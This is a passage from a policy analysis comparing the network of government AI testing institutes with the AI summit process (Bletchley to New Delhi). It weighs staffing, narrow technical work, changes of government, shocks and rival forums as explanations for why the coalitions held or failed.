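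Permanent staff in the member countries probably matter more to whether a coalition lasts than its own staff and money, which explain little. The network began without a secretariat, while the French government had the resources to host participants from more than 100 countries. But the network's members have institutes whose employees test AI models as their regular job and need to compare methods whether or not ministers are meeting. Preparing a summit is a temporary task that passes to another country's officials the next time.

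The kind of work members share better explains whether a coalition holds. Institutes in the network could repeat a test in another language without agreeing on whether AI needs more regulation. In Paris, governments had to accept or reject a single political text covering topics from open models to energy. Britain wanted more detail and the United States feared regulation, so one text was unlikely to satisfy both, and each could object simply by not signing.

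Under the two models, comparing test methods is mostly a compatibility problem. A member that leaves the network loses access to other testers' results and its say in the common guidance. By contrast, a government that refuses to sign a summit declaration loses little, because it can still attend the next summit and sign a different text, as the United States and Britain did in New Delhi.

A change of government affected both cases. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where the United States publicly refused to sign the declaration, and his administration then stayed out of two of the network's joint tests. Technical work was easier to interrupt and resume, because the remaining members could carry on without the United States and nobody had to renegotiate a declaration when it returned. Britain had also changed government since the Seoul summit, but its complaint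 that the Paris text neglected national security reflected a concern that went back to Bletchley.

Shocks seem better at starting coalitions than at keeping them together. The September 2026 call came about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. No comparable accident preceded the Paris summit. The closest thing to a shock was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model three weeks earlier, which made American politicians more worried about losing their lead and probably made agreement on safety harder. But the network survived the same period, so a shock alone cannot explain the difference.

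The last explanation, competition from other forums, had a limited effect. By February 2025, governments that cared about testing could pursue it through the institutes' network, so they had less to lose by rejecting the summit's text. The network had no close rival, because no other group of governments was comparing test results in the same way. Rival forums mattered more in November 2026, when Japan had the Hiroshima process to promote and Britain was planning for the G20.

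The explanation that best fits the two cases is that narrow technical work helps coalitions hold together, although two cases are too few to prove it. SC 42, another technical group, has also kept its rival members together. Pax Silica is an exception, since it covers everything from minerals to data centres and still grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months. It could offer the prospect of access to American technology, which suggests that rewards can also hold a coalition together.

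The members of the institutes' network have stayed together partly by keeping its scope narrow and leaving out the question of how much risk is too much. This limits what the network can do, because any agreement to hold back dangerous models would require an answer. In the network's current work, each new member makes the others better off, but if the members took up that question, each would have a reason to let the others go first.
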